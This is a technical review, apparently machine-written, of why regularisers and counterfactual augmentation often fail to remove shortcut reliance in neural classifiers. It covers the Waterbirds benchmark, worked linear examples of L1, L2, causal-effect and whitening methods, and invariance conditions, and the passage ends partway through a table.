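# Why regularisers and counterfactual augmentation often fail to remove shortcut reliance in neural classifiers

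## Shortcuts, invariance and the two kinds of remedy

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained classifier to base its predictions on a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not where the classifier is later used. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite the example of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from marks specific to each hospital. The marks were unrelated to the patients' lungs, but they predicted pneumonia because some hospitals saw more cases than others.

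The two common remedies are regularisers and counterfactual augmentation. A regulariser is a term or constraint that engineers add to training to steer the network towards some solutions over others. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples, edited to differ from the originals in some chosen respect. Both remedies often leave the shortcut in place or cause other problems, largely because the property each one constrains differs slightly from the one its users want.

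### The Waterbirds example

The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it from two existing collections by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

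In the bird images, the background is the shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes when the classifier is used. The bird's bill and plumage are core features, whose relation to the label stays the same. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, adopt a definition from earlier work by Makar and colleagues, which adds that shortcuts are easy to represent. This partly explains why networks learn them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, instead define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Other research communities use the terms "spurious correlations" or "the Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding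 to unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender complain, with some justification, that these communities mostly cite only their own work.

Many correlations are harmless. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) calls a correlation spurious when some factor carries information about both the input and the label in the training data, but nothing guarantees that its link with the label will hold elsewhere. The paper contrasts this with the word "boring", which may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance but is not a shortcut, because it bears directly on the reviewer's verdict. Relying on backgrounds can be harmless too. If an app only ever received photographs with the same 95% pairing as the training set, the background would be a legitimate aid, and a classifier that ignored it might well do worse. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi,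 2026) points out that when the core features are noisy, the shortcut carries information about the label that they lack, so making a classifier robust worsens its performance on data that resemble the training set.

Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on facts about later use that the training data do not contain. Alavi cites a stronger, formal version of this point, which is that two causal models can generate exactly the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. Any remedy must use knowledge from outside the data or rely on chance.

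### The invariance that a remedy should produce

Write $x(z)$ for the picture of a given bird on background $z$, and $f$ for the classifier. The aim is

$$f(x(z)) = f(x(z')) \quad \text{for all backgrounds } z \text{ and } z'.$$

In words, the prediction for an image stays the same when only the shortcut changes. A gull should be classified as a waterbird whether the background is sea or bamboo forest. Feder and colleagues call this property counterfactual invariance. Their example is a clinical note, where $x(z)$ is the text that would have existed had the patient, with the same diagnosis, been at hospital $z$. Anyone with the cut-out birds from Waterbirds can make the counterfactual image, but nobody can observe the counterfactual note, and most of the practical difficulty starts with such missing counterfactuals.

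A classifier that labels every picture "landbird" satisfies the equation, so invariance is useful only if the classifier is also accurate. The equation also covers only the shortcut that somebody has named. A classifier can be invariant to the background and still depend on a photographer's watermark.

### Regularisers

Hong and colleagues write the general form of training with a regulariser as a sum:

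$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda R.$$

The first term measures how far the predictions $\hat{y}$ lie from the true labels $y$ on the training set. $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its strength. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, training yields a smaller $R$ but a worse fit to the labels. The effect of the penalty on the model then depends on what $R$ measures.

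A weight penalty measures the size of the weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, $\sum_i |w_i|$, and it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, $\sum_i w_i^2$, and it shrinks weights without usually removing them. Both are easy to apply because they require no advance knowledge of the shortcut, but for the same reason they treat a weight on water no differently from a weight on bills. Some refinements do use prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues, for instance, apply no L1 or L2 penalty to features that domain experts already know to cause the outcome.

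An invariance penalty measures how much the classifier's outputs or errors vary with a named attribute or across environments. An environment is a part of the training data, such as one hospital's records, in which the shortcut has its own strength of correlation with the label. The most direct version sums the disagreements, $|f(x(z)) - f(x(z'))|$, over pairs of inputs that differ only in the shortcut. Without such pairs, engineers can penalise any dependence between the prediction and an image's background among images with the same true label, which requires background labels for the training images. Or they can look for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is best in every environment, which requires knowing each example's environment. Feder and colleagues point out that satisfying the independence criterion that fits the classifier's causal setting is necessary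 for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient.

### Counterfactual augmentation

Augmentation changes the training data and leaves the loss unchanged. It requires valid edits, which alter what they should and nothing else. The term covers two quite different kinds of edit.

A label-preserving edit changes the suspected shortcut and keeps the label. For example, a gull moved from a lake to a forest is still labelled a waterbird. With enough such copies in the training data, the background no longer predicts the label, which gives the classifier evidence that the background is irrelevant. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) is a recent example. Its method must first separate the bird from the background, which it does on Waterbirds with a detector trained on 287 hand-labelled masks.

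A label-flipping edit makes a minimal change to the core features that also changes the correct label. For example, someone replaces the gull with a woodpecker, keeps the lake, and relabels the picture "landbird". This gives the classifier evidence about which features matter. Feder and colleagues explain that the shortcut features are identical in the original and the edited copy while the labels differ, so a classifier that relies solely on those features must get one of the two wrong. In text, such an edit might turn a favourable film review into a hostile one by changing a few words.

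The two kinds of edit correspond to two kinds of test. An invariance test edits something irrelevant to the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the label and checks that the prediction changes. Passing one is little evidence of passing the other, since a classifier that always answers "landbird" passes every invariance test but fails every sensitivity test.

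If a bird is swapped for one of the other class but the picture keeps its old label, what would have been a sound label-flipping example becomes a false accept, meaning an edit that a person or an automatic checker accepted as label-preserving although it altered the core features. Alavi uses this swap to inject errors into training at a controlled rate. Machine-made edits can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the background unchanged. When Alavi had a generative editor change the pictures, at most 0.3% of the edits damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background.

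Coverage, the share of the relevant features that the available edits change, also matters. The relevant features are the shortcuts for label-preserving edits and the core features for label-flipping edits. An edit that replaces backgrounds, for example, does not address a shortcut based on watermarks. In language, even the scope of a single edit can be unclear. Feder and colleagues ask whether turning an American text into a British one means changing "congress" to "parliament" as well as "colors" to "colours". They also warn that a person told to rewrite sentences without negation words may use some other telltale phrase instead, which creates a new shortcut.

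*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) groups the methods it benchmarks by how much information about the shortcut they require, which is a useful way to sort the field. General-purpose regularisation and augmentation require none. Targeted augmentation requires the shortcut's type (background, for example) but no shortcut labels for individual images. Other methods require a shortcut label for each image or try to infer one.

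### Measuring success

Average accuracy is a poor guide to shortcut reliance. As a hypothetical example, three classifiers are tested on 2,000 pictures with equal numbers of each kind of bird and the Waterbirds pairing of birds with backgrounds. One classifier uses only the background, one only the bird, and one a mixture of the two.

| | Background only | Mixture | Bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water (950 images) | 100% | 98% | 95% |
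| Waterbirds on land (50) | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| Landbirds on land (950) | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water (50) | 0% | 40% | 95% |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the pairing reversed | 5% | 41% | 95% |
| Flip rate | 100% | at least 60% | 0% |

The mixture classifies 931 + 18 + 931 + 20 = 1,900 pictures correctly, which is 95%, but it misclassifies nearly two thirds of the waterbirds on land. Average accuracy does not distinguish the three because the two awkward groups make up only 5% of the pictures.

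Real networks show the same gap as the invented ones between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy over the groups defined by combinations of label and shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Adding a very strong L2 penalty lowered the average by only 1.6 points, to 95.7%, but lowered worst-group accuracy by 38.7 points, to 21.3%. They argue that the ordinary network interpolated, meaning it fitted every training example without error, including those in rare groups. The penalised network could not fit every example, and training it to minimise average loss concentrated the errors in the rare group, where accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training images. With the same kind of penalty, training to minimise the worst group's loss instead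 gave 84.6% test accuracy on that group.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels and enough images in the rare groups to give a reliable estimate. Sagawa and colleagues could balance their validation and test sets because they created the images themselves, but most practitioners cannot balance theirs. Delzer and Bender find that when the validation data share the training correlation, there are too few minority examples to choose a model and its settings reliably.

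A related but cruder measure is accuracy on test data where the correlation is reversed. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) splits the Waterbirds test images into an Original set with the usual pairing and a Flip set with the opposite one. It also scores saliency maps, which estimate the pixels that drive a prediction, but these scores were a weak substitute for Flip accuracy. Across all the models trained, the saliency score explained about 8% of the variation in Flip accuracy, and the model with the best saliency score had the worst Flip accuracy.

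The flip rate is the share of examples whose predicted label changes when only the shortcut is edited. It comes closest to the invariance equation and requires valid edits but no true labels. For the mixture in the table, the group accuracies give a lower bound. If 98% of waterbirds are classified correctly on water and 36% of comparable birds are classified correctly on land, at least 62% must change their predicted label when the background changes. The same subtraction gives 58% for landbirds. However, the flip rate can be low even when a network relies on the shortcut. Alavi trained networks on images with eight redundant shortcuts and found that editing one rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still favoured the original label. A test based on flips detected no shortcuts in three of five training runs, while a test based on changes in the classifier's numerical score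 detected all eight.

In a linear model, where the prediction is a weighted sum of features, one can read the shortcut's weight directly instead of relying on these indirect measures. Hong and colleagues set the target as zero weight on every shortcut feature and, though this part is easy to forget, the true coefficient on every causal feature.

### What failure can mean

In the simplest failure, the classifier still relies on the shortcut after treatment. Changing the background flips its predictions at a high rate, and it still classifies waterbirds on land as landbirds.

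A remedy can also destroy core features along with the shortcut, a failure called over-regularisation. Hong and colleagues argue that weight penalties are prone to this. The flip rate may then be low even though accuracy drops everywhere, including on gulls over the sea. In the extreme case, the classifier gives the same answer for every input. An evaluation that measures only invariance would therefore count over-regularisation as a success.

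A remedy can also shift a classifier's reliance to another shortcut, an outcome Li and colleagues named after the fairground game Whac-A-Mole. Researchers cannot detect this shift with the original Waterbirds dataset, which has only one planted shortcut. They can also miss it if they measure only worst-group accuracy, because with two shortcuts the worst group is generally the one where both conflict with the label. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate accuracy drop for each shortcut, measured on images where only that shortcut conflicts with the label.

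## Mathematical analyses of weight penalties

A weight penalty depends only on the sizes of the weights, and the training loss falls when the model uses any feature that predicts the labels. Neither measures whether a feature will still predict the labels in later use, so a core feature has no inherent advantage over a shortcut that fits as well. Whether the penalty raises or lowers the shortcut's weight depends on the features' scales and correlations. In linear models, both effects can be worked out by hand.

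### When the core feature is noisy

Suppose that two classes are equally common, a core feature $c$ indicates the right class for 90% of training examples, and a shortcut $s$ does so for 95%. Both take the values +1 and −1, and their errors are independent within each class. The evidence that each supplies is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. This is ln(90/10) = 2.20 for the core feature and ln(95/5) = 2.94 for the shortcut. The best predictor on the training distribution adds the two:

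$$\text{score} = 2.20\,c + 2.94\,s.$$

When the features disagree, the score has the same sign as the shortcut, which is right in about 68% of such cases. The best predictor therefore always chooses the label indicated by the shortcut, and the core feature changes only the predictor's confidence. More training data would not help, because this predictor is already the best one for unlimited data.

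An L1 or L2 penalty does not change which feature determines the prediction when the core feature and the shortcut disagree. If the core feature has the larger weight, swapping the two weights leaves the penalty unchanged but lowers the loss, because the shortcut is right in more of the disagreements. Weights that favour the core feature therefore cannot be the minimum at any penalty strength.

An L1 penalty can make shortcut reliance worse. With the logistic loss (the standard loss for two-class problems) averaged over examples, a penalty strength between 0.27 and 0.45 keeps only the shortcut, and a strength above 0.45 sets both weights to zero. No strength keeps only the core feature. This is a simple case of over-regularisation, since the penalty removes the useful feature first.

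### When the core features are perfect

Noise is not the only cause. In the next two examples, the core features determine a numerical target exactly.

Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be independent core features with variance 1, and let the target be $Y = U_1 + U_2$. The training data also contain a shortcut $S = (U_1 + U_2)/\sqrt{2}$, scaled to have variance 1. A model can fit $Y$ exactly with weights of 1 on each core feature, with a weight of $\sqrt{2}$ on $S$ alone, or with a mixture. A weak penalty favours whichever of these exact fits has the smallest penalty. Under L1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the core features and 1.41 for the shortcut, so all the weight goes to $S$. Under L2, the penalty is 2 for either pure solution but only 1 for weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71 on $U_1$, $U_2$ and $S$, so the weight is split.

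If $S$ later becomes independent noise with the same variance, the L1 model has a mean squared error of 4, compared with 1 for the L2 model and 2 for always predicting zero. L1 fails here because using the one shortcut is sparser than using the two core features it summarises. A background that summarises many small details of plumage has the same advantage.

In the second example, $Y = U$, and $S$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $U$. Both have variance 1. Because $S$ is an imperfect copy, the only exact fit puts a weight of 1 on $U$ and 0 on $S$, and ordinary least squares finds it. Adding an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ to the mean squared error (a method known as ridge regression) gives

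$$w_U = \frac{\lambda + 0.19}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.81}, \qquad w_S = \frac{0.9\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.81}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the weight on the shortcut is 0.09/0.40 = 0.225, where without a penalty it was zero.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Weight on $U$ | Weight on $S$ | Ratio of $S$ to $U$ | Error, correlation intact | Error, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
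| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 1.9 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

As the penalty gets stronger, the weight on the shortcut $S$ peaks at 0.31 and then falls, but its ratio to the weight on $U$ keeps rising towards 0.9. For example, penalty strengths of 0.1 and 1.9 give the same weight on $S$, but at 1.9 the weight on $U$ is less than half as large. A classifier uses only the sign of its score, so its decisions depend on this ratio. Tracking the weight on $S$ alone could therefore make the penalty look successful.

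The reason lies in how ridge regression treats the sum and the difference of $U$ and $S$. Scaled to unit length, the sum direction has variance 1.9 and the difference direction has variance 0.1. Ridge regression multiplies the weight along a direction of variance $d$ by $d/(d+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the sum direction keeps 95% of its weight and the difference direction keeps 50%. The weight on $S$ is half the gap between these factors, (0.95 − 0.50)/2 = 0.225. Without a penalty, both factors are 1, so the weight on $S$ is zero. Only the difference direction separates the core feature from its shortcut, and L2 shrinks it most because it has the least variance.

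### Known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts

Hong and colleagues set out to prove when penalties of this kind work. Their linear model has three groups of features. Known concepts, $C$, are causes of the outcome identified by domain experts, such as a beak in a picture of a bird. Unknown concepts, $U$, are causes that nobody has measured, and shortcuts, $S$, correlate with the outcome but do not cause it. A pretrained network extracts the unknown concepts and the shortcuts together, so the engineer cannot tell them apart.

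Their L1 and L2 penalties apply only to the weights on the mixed group, written $w_{us}$. A third penalty, EYE (Expert Yielded Estimates), also includes the known concepts:

$$R_{\text{EYE}} = \lVert w_{us}\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert w_{us}\rVert_1^2 + \lVert w_c\rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ are the L1 and L2 penalties. The formula favours models that spread weight over known concepts and use few of the other features. The last penalty, causal effect regularisation, is a version of L2 that divides each squared weight by an estimate of the feature's causal effect on the outcome, so it very heavily penalises weight on features with an estimated effect near zero.

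Proposition 1 in the paper has two parts. The first, that L1 and EYE do not guarantee a smaller weight on the shortcut, is correct. The proof for L1 uses a shortcut identical to an unknown concept, so every non-negative split of the weight between them has the same L1 penalty. The example with $Y = U_1 + U_2$ is stronger because L1 has a single best solution, which uses only the shortcut. This example also covers EYE, which equals twice the L1 penalty when the known concepts have zero weight.

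The second part states that L2 and causal effect regularisation never increase the shortcut's weight:

$$|w_S^{\text{with penalty}}| \le |w_S^{\text{without}}|.$$

The proposition is false as stated. The example with correlation 0.9 is a counterexample because L2 raises the weight from 0 to 0.225, and adding an independent known concept to match the paper's setting does not change this. The full proof in the supplement rotates the features into uncorrelated directions and correctly shows that the weight along each direction shrinks under L2. It then treats these as the weights on the original features, without rotating back. An original weight can be the difference between two rotated ones, and a difference can grow while both of its terms shrink. L2 does guarantee that the sum of squares of the penalised weights falls, in this case from 1 to 0.58. Hong and colleagues' experiments include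 a case in which L2 increased dependence on the shortcut, which is consistent with the counterexample.

Proposition 2 gives conditions for removing the shortcut completely when there is one feature of each kind and $S = \delta_c C + \delta_u U$ exactly. Suppose all the coefficients are positive. Starting from the true weights, a model can put weight $t$ on $S$ and keep an exact fit by lowering the weight on $C$ by $\delta_c t$ and the weight on $U$ by $\delta_u t$. For small $t$, this changes the L1 penalty by $t(1 - \delta_c - \delta_u)$. The weight on $S$ therefore stays at zero only if $\delta_c + \delta_u \le 1$, which is the paper's condition for L1.

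Hong and colleagues add that standardising every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 makes $\delta_c + \delta_u = 1$, so that the condition holds automatically. It does not. If $r$ is the correlation between $C$ and $U$, unit variance for $S$ requires

$$(\delta_c + \delta_u)^2 = 1 + 2(1-r)\,\delta_c\delta_u.$$

The right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever both coefficients are positive and $C$ and $U$ are not perfectly correlated. Standardising therefore makes the L1 condition fail.

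The proof's second mistake is to penalise the weight on $C$, although the paper's definition of L1 exempts known concepts. Correcting this partly restores the case for standardising. With the exemption, the penalty changes by $t(1-\delta_u)$, and $\delta_u$ stays below 1 after standardising unless $C$ and $U$ are negatively correlated. The table shows how much the exemption matters when $Y = C + U$, $C$ and $U$ are independent, and $S = 0.6\,C + 0.8\,U$. All the features have variance 1, and each penalty is just strong enough to break ties.

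| Penalty | Weight on $C$ | Weight on $U$ | Weight on $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $C$ exempt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L1, $C$ penalised | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| L2, $C$ exempt | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| EYE | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Causal effect (estimates of 1 for $C$ and $U$, 0.001 for $S$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

EYE keeps some weight on the shortcut here, although Hong and colleagues claim that standardising satisfies EYE's condition too. L2 with $C$ exempt removes the shortcut completely only if $S$ contains nothing of $U$ or $U$ has no effect on $Y$. L1's success does not extend to a shortcut that summarises two unknown concepts, even after standardising. The paper's broad conclusion that weight penalties are least reliable when the shortcut overlaps with unidentified causes still holds after these corrections, but its reassuring claims about L2 and standardising do not.

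### Supplying the missing information

Causal effect regularisation does well in the table because the estimated effects already identify the shortcut. The method comes from Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, in *Causal Effect Regularization*, who designed it for cases where nobody knows in advance which attributes are spurious. It has two stages. The first estimates the causal effect of each attribute on the label, meaning the expected change in the label if someone changed the attribute. The second trains the classifier with a penalty on the squared gap between that estimate, $TE_a$, and the attribute's effect on the classifier's output:

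$$R = \sum_a \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x_a) - f(x_{a'}) - TE_a\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $x_{a'}$ is the input as it would have been with a different value of attribute $a$. In this general form, the penalty acts on outputs and requires counterfactual inputs. It becomes a weight penalty only in the linear case, where each weight's penalty is divided by the absolute value of the estimated effect.

The hard part is then the first stage, estimating the effect. Kumar and colleagues show that the effect can be identified from the data in some common situations, for example when annotators labelled each input from the input alone and engineers can generate inputs with the attribute changed. In other situations, hidden common causes can bias the estimate. Kumar and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate large errors in these estimates, and prove that for a simple linear classifier it needs only the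 correct ranking of the effects.

In the example with correlation 0.9, suppose the true effects are 1 for $U$ and 0 for $S$, but the estimates are 0.5 and 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the squared version of the penalty gives weights of 0.75 on $U$ and 0.11 on $S$, so the shortcut has half the weight it had under plain L2. If the estimates are swapped, the weights are 0.25 on $U$ and 0.57 on $S$. The penalty is therefore useful even with poor estimates if they rank the features correctly, but it does more damage than plain L2 if they rank them incorrectly.

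### Tuning the strength in high dimensions

Engineers usually choose the penalty strength by testing on held-out data that resemble the training set. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed the effect of this choice on ridge regression with many features and limited examples. To measure the learned spurious correlation, they take an input such as a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an independently drawn object, and keep the background. They then compute the covariance between the model's new output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

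With no penalty and more examples than features, this covariance is zero on average over the random noise in the labels. Least squares returns the true weights plus an error that depends only on that noise. With a penalty, the covariance settles close to

$$\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}P_S\,\Sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ holds the true weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, and $P_S$ keeps only the spurious ones. The quantity $\tau$ is an effective penalty strength, larger than $\lambda$ because the data are limited. For the example with correlation 0.9, the formula reduces to 0.9 times the ridge weight on $S$, with $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$.

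The covariance therefore rises and then falls as the penalty strengthens, like the shortcut's weight in the first table. It starts near zero and returns to zero once the penalty has shrunk the whole output. Bombari and Mondelli prove that in-distribution loss is lowest at a penalty strength where the covariance is still rising. The proof assumes normally distributed data, uncorrelated core features of equal variance and enough examples per feature. Under those conditions, tuning the penalty on in-distribution data gives a model with more spurious correlation than using no penalty. The tuned model predicts better on such data, partly because the background is informative there.

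Removing the penalty would seem to be the obvious fix, but it does not carry over to large networks. When Bombari and Mondelli trained a wide two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, substantial spurious correlation remained at almost zero penalty. They explain this with a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights. If its parameters far outnumber the training examples, its predictions match those of ridge regression with strength

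$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

In this formula, $2d$ is the number of input features, $n$ the number of examples and $p$ the number of parameters, and $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how far the network's activation function departs from a straight line. The first term remains when $\lambda = 0$. With 800 features and 2,000 examples, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 for the common tanh activation, and the model learned a clear spurious correlation. For an almost linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005, and the correlation nearly vanished. The theorem does not cover networks that also train their first layer, so the explanation for those networks is based on the similarity of the measured curves.

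### Dependence on scale

A weight's size depends on the units of its feature. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the numbers a thousand times larger, so the same predictions need a weight a thousand times smaller. The L2 penalty on that weight is then almost zero.

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, give an exact formula for this effect. They study models that predict from labelled examples supplied at prediction time, and their linear version is ordinary ridge regression. A patient's health signal $C$ and an artefact $S$ of the hospital's equipment are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the model receives the artefact multiplied by a scale $\alpha$. Let $\rho_C$ and $\rho_S$ be their covariances with the outcome, and let $w_S$ be the weight on the scaled artefact. Each unit of $C$ then contributes $\rho_C/(1+\lambda)$ to the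 prediction, while each unit of $S$ contributes

$$\alpha\,w_S = \rho_S\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha^2+\lambda}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the artefact's contribution is about 1% of $\rho_S$ when $\alpha = 0.1$, 50% when $\alpha = 1$ and 99% when $\alpha = 10$. When the scales are equal, the penalty shrinks both contributions by the same factor. When the artefact has the larger scale, a stronger penalty increases its relative contribution.

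Vlontzos and colleagues point out that no finite penalty strength brings $w_S$ to zero. Their setting is harder than the example with correlation 0.9 because a hidden factor, such as patient demographics, influences both the artefact and the outcome. The artefact then carries information about the outcome that $C$ lacks, so even unpenalised regression uses it.

### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

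Similar behaviour appears in classifiers trained without any explicit penalty. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss drives its weights towards the direction of the max-margin classifier. That classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^{\top}x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for every example } i.$$

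The margin is the score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. Puli and colleagues (2023) found that the max-margin classifier relies on a shortcut if the shortcut's scale is large enough. The classifier fits most examples with the shortcut and the exceptions with irrelevant noise features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) draws on this result, among other earlier work.

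This can happen even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Suppose the core feature equals the label in all 1,000 training examples, while a shortcut with values +5 and −5 agrees with the label in 950. Each example also has its own feature of size 20, which represents the many incidental details of an image. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone separates the classes with a margin of 1, and the sum of squared weights is 1. The max-margin solution achieves the same margin with a sum of only 0.34. In the 950 examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, the core feature contributes 0.34 to the margin and the shortcut contributes 0.59. Small weights on the individual features supply the rest, and they are largest for the 50 exceptions.

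The classifier has learned no weights for the incidental details of a new exception, such as a waterbird on land, so the margin is 0.34 − 0.59 = −0.25 and it misclassifies the example. Average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is zero, even though the core feature is never wrong. If the shortcut's values are +1 and −1 instead, the core feature contributes 0.51 and the shortcut 0.31, and the classifier gets new exceptions right.

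The memorised individual features act as a ridge penalty. In this example, the weights on the core feature and the shortcut exactly match those from ridge regression with strength 20²/1,000 = 0.4. Without the individual features, the 50 exceptions would force the shortcut's weight to zero.

### Whitening

Standardising the features removes differences in scale but leaves their correlations, and the features in the example with correlation 0.9 were already standardised. Whitening removes both by centring the data, then rotating and rescaling it so that the features are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1. Holstege and colleagues apply it to linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the internal representation of a pretrained network.

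Their explanation starts from the L2 penalty in whitened coordinates. If $v_j$ is the weight along direction $j$ and $d_j$ was that direction's original variance, the ordinary penalty equals

$$\lambda \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{d_j}.$$

The penalty is therefore larger for low-variance directions. Fitting the probe to whitened data changes the penalty to $\lambda\sum_j v_j^2$, which weights every direction equally. In the example with correlation 0.9, ridge regression on whitened data gives a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on $U$ and exactly 0 on $S$, at every penalty strength $\lambda$.

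Under squared loss, whitening restores the proportions between weights that unpenalised regression would find, so it helps only if those proportions are good. With the 90% core feature and the 95% shortcut, unpenalised least squares gives weights of 0.32 and 0.67. Whitening preserves this two-to-one ratio in favour of the shortcut, whereas a strong ridge penalty on the original features would narrow it to about nine to eight.

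The main theorem in the whitening paper has the same limit. It covers the max-margin classifier when there are more noise features than examples and both numbers grow. The classifier's weights on the core feature and the shortcut are then those that unpenalised least squares would find with unlimited data. With the low noise of the paper's simulations (a standard deviation of 0.1), the core feature contributes 0.97 and the shortcut 0.02. If the standard deviation is raised to 1 for both features, they contribute 0.40 and 0.24.

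The theorem also assumes that the number of training points grows without limit. In the example with 1,000 training points, exact whitening would return the same flawed classifier, because every training margin already equals 1 and only one combination of the training inputs produces those margins.

In tests on real images, using probes on a standard image network, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. It also helped on CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Whitening requires little computation and no labels for the shortcut, but if the covariance matrix is near-singular, its estimate needs correcting to avoid inflating noise.

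On MultiNLI, a text dataset in which negation words are the shortcut, whitening moved the classifier towards lower-variance directions, as the theory predicts, but did not significantly change its worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature in this dataset, and that the task may even require the classifier to use it.

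## Mathematical analyses of invariance penalties

Unlike a weight penalty, an invariance penalty uses labels for the shortcut or the environment, but it can still leave a classifier relying on the shortcut. The condition it imposes may not match how the data were generated, or the environments may be too few or too similar to reveal the shortcut. A network can also meet the condition by memorising its training examples, and in some problems an invariant classifier exists but no fast algorithm can find it.

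### Two kinds of independence

Without counterfactual inputs, engineers can penalise departures from a statistical property that every invariant classifier should have. Let $Y$ be the label and $Z$ the attribute, here the background. One such property is independence, $f(X) \perp Z$, where the classifier predicts "waterbird" equally often on water and on land. Another is independence given the label, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, which requires equal rates only among birds of the same class.

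Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and the background matches the bird 90% of the time. A perfect classifier answers "waterbird" for 90% of the pictures on water and 10% of those on land, a gap of 0.8. Within each label the gap is 0, because on either background the classifier always answers "waterbird" for waterbirds and never for landbirds.

A penalty on the outright gap therefore penalises even a perfect classifier. A classifier that ignores the background can close the gap only by ignoring the bird as well, which gives 50% accuracy. The best classifier with no outright gap reaches 60%, but it has to use the background, so here the penalty creates the dependence it was meant to remove. Such a classifier could, for example, classify every picture on water correctly but call most landbirds on land "waterbird", so that it predicts "waterbird" for 90% of the pictures on each background.

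However, outright independence is sometimes the right condition. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the choice depends on the causal structure of the data. If the label causes the input, as when a reviewer writes a text to explain a star rating, every counterfactually invariant classifier makes predictions that are independent of the attribute given the label. If the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute, every such classifier makes predictions that are independent of the attribute outright.

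Their example of the second structure is a website where readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Book reviews may be more positive than clothing reviews, and book buyers may also vote "helpful" more readily, so a positive tone predicts votes without causing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the reviews are clear and half are positive, independently. An unclear negative review has a 10% chance of being rated helpful, clarity adds 50 percentage points, and a positive tone goes with another 30. A classifier that uses only clarity ignores tone, and its outright gap is 0. But among reviews rated helpful, 69% of the positive ones are clear, compared with 86% of the negative ones, because unclear negative reviews are rarely rated helpful. The gap given the label is therefore 0.16, and penalising it would push the classifier away from the right answer.

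*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) extends the analysis to several attributes at once. In its basic model, the core features cause the label and have the same distribution in every environment.

| Link between attribute and label | Example | Condition that the core features satisfy |
|---|---|---|
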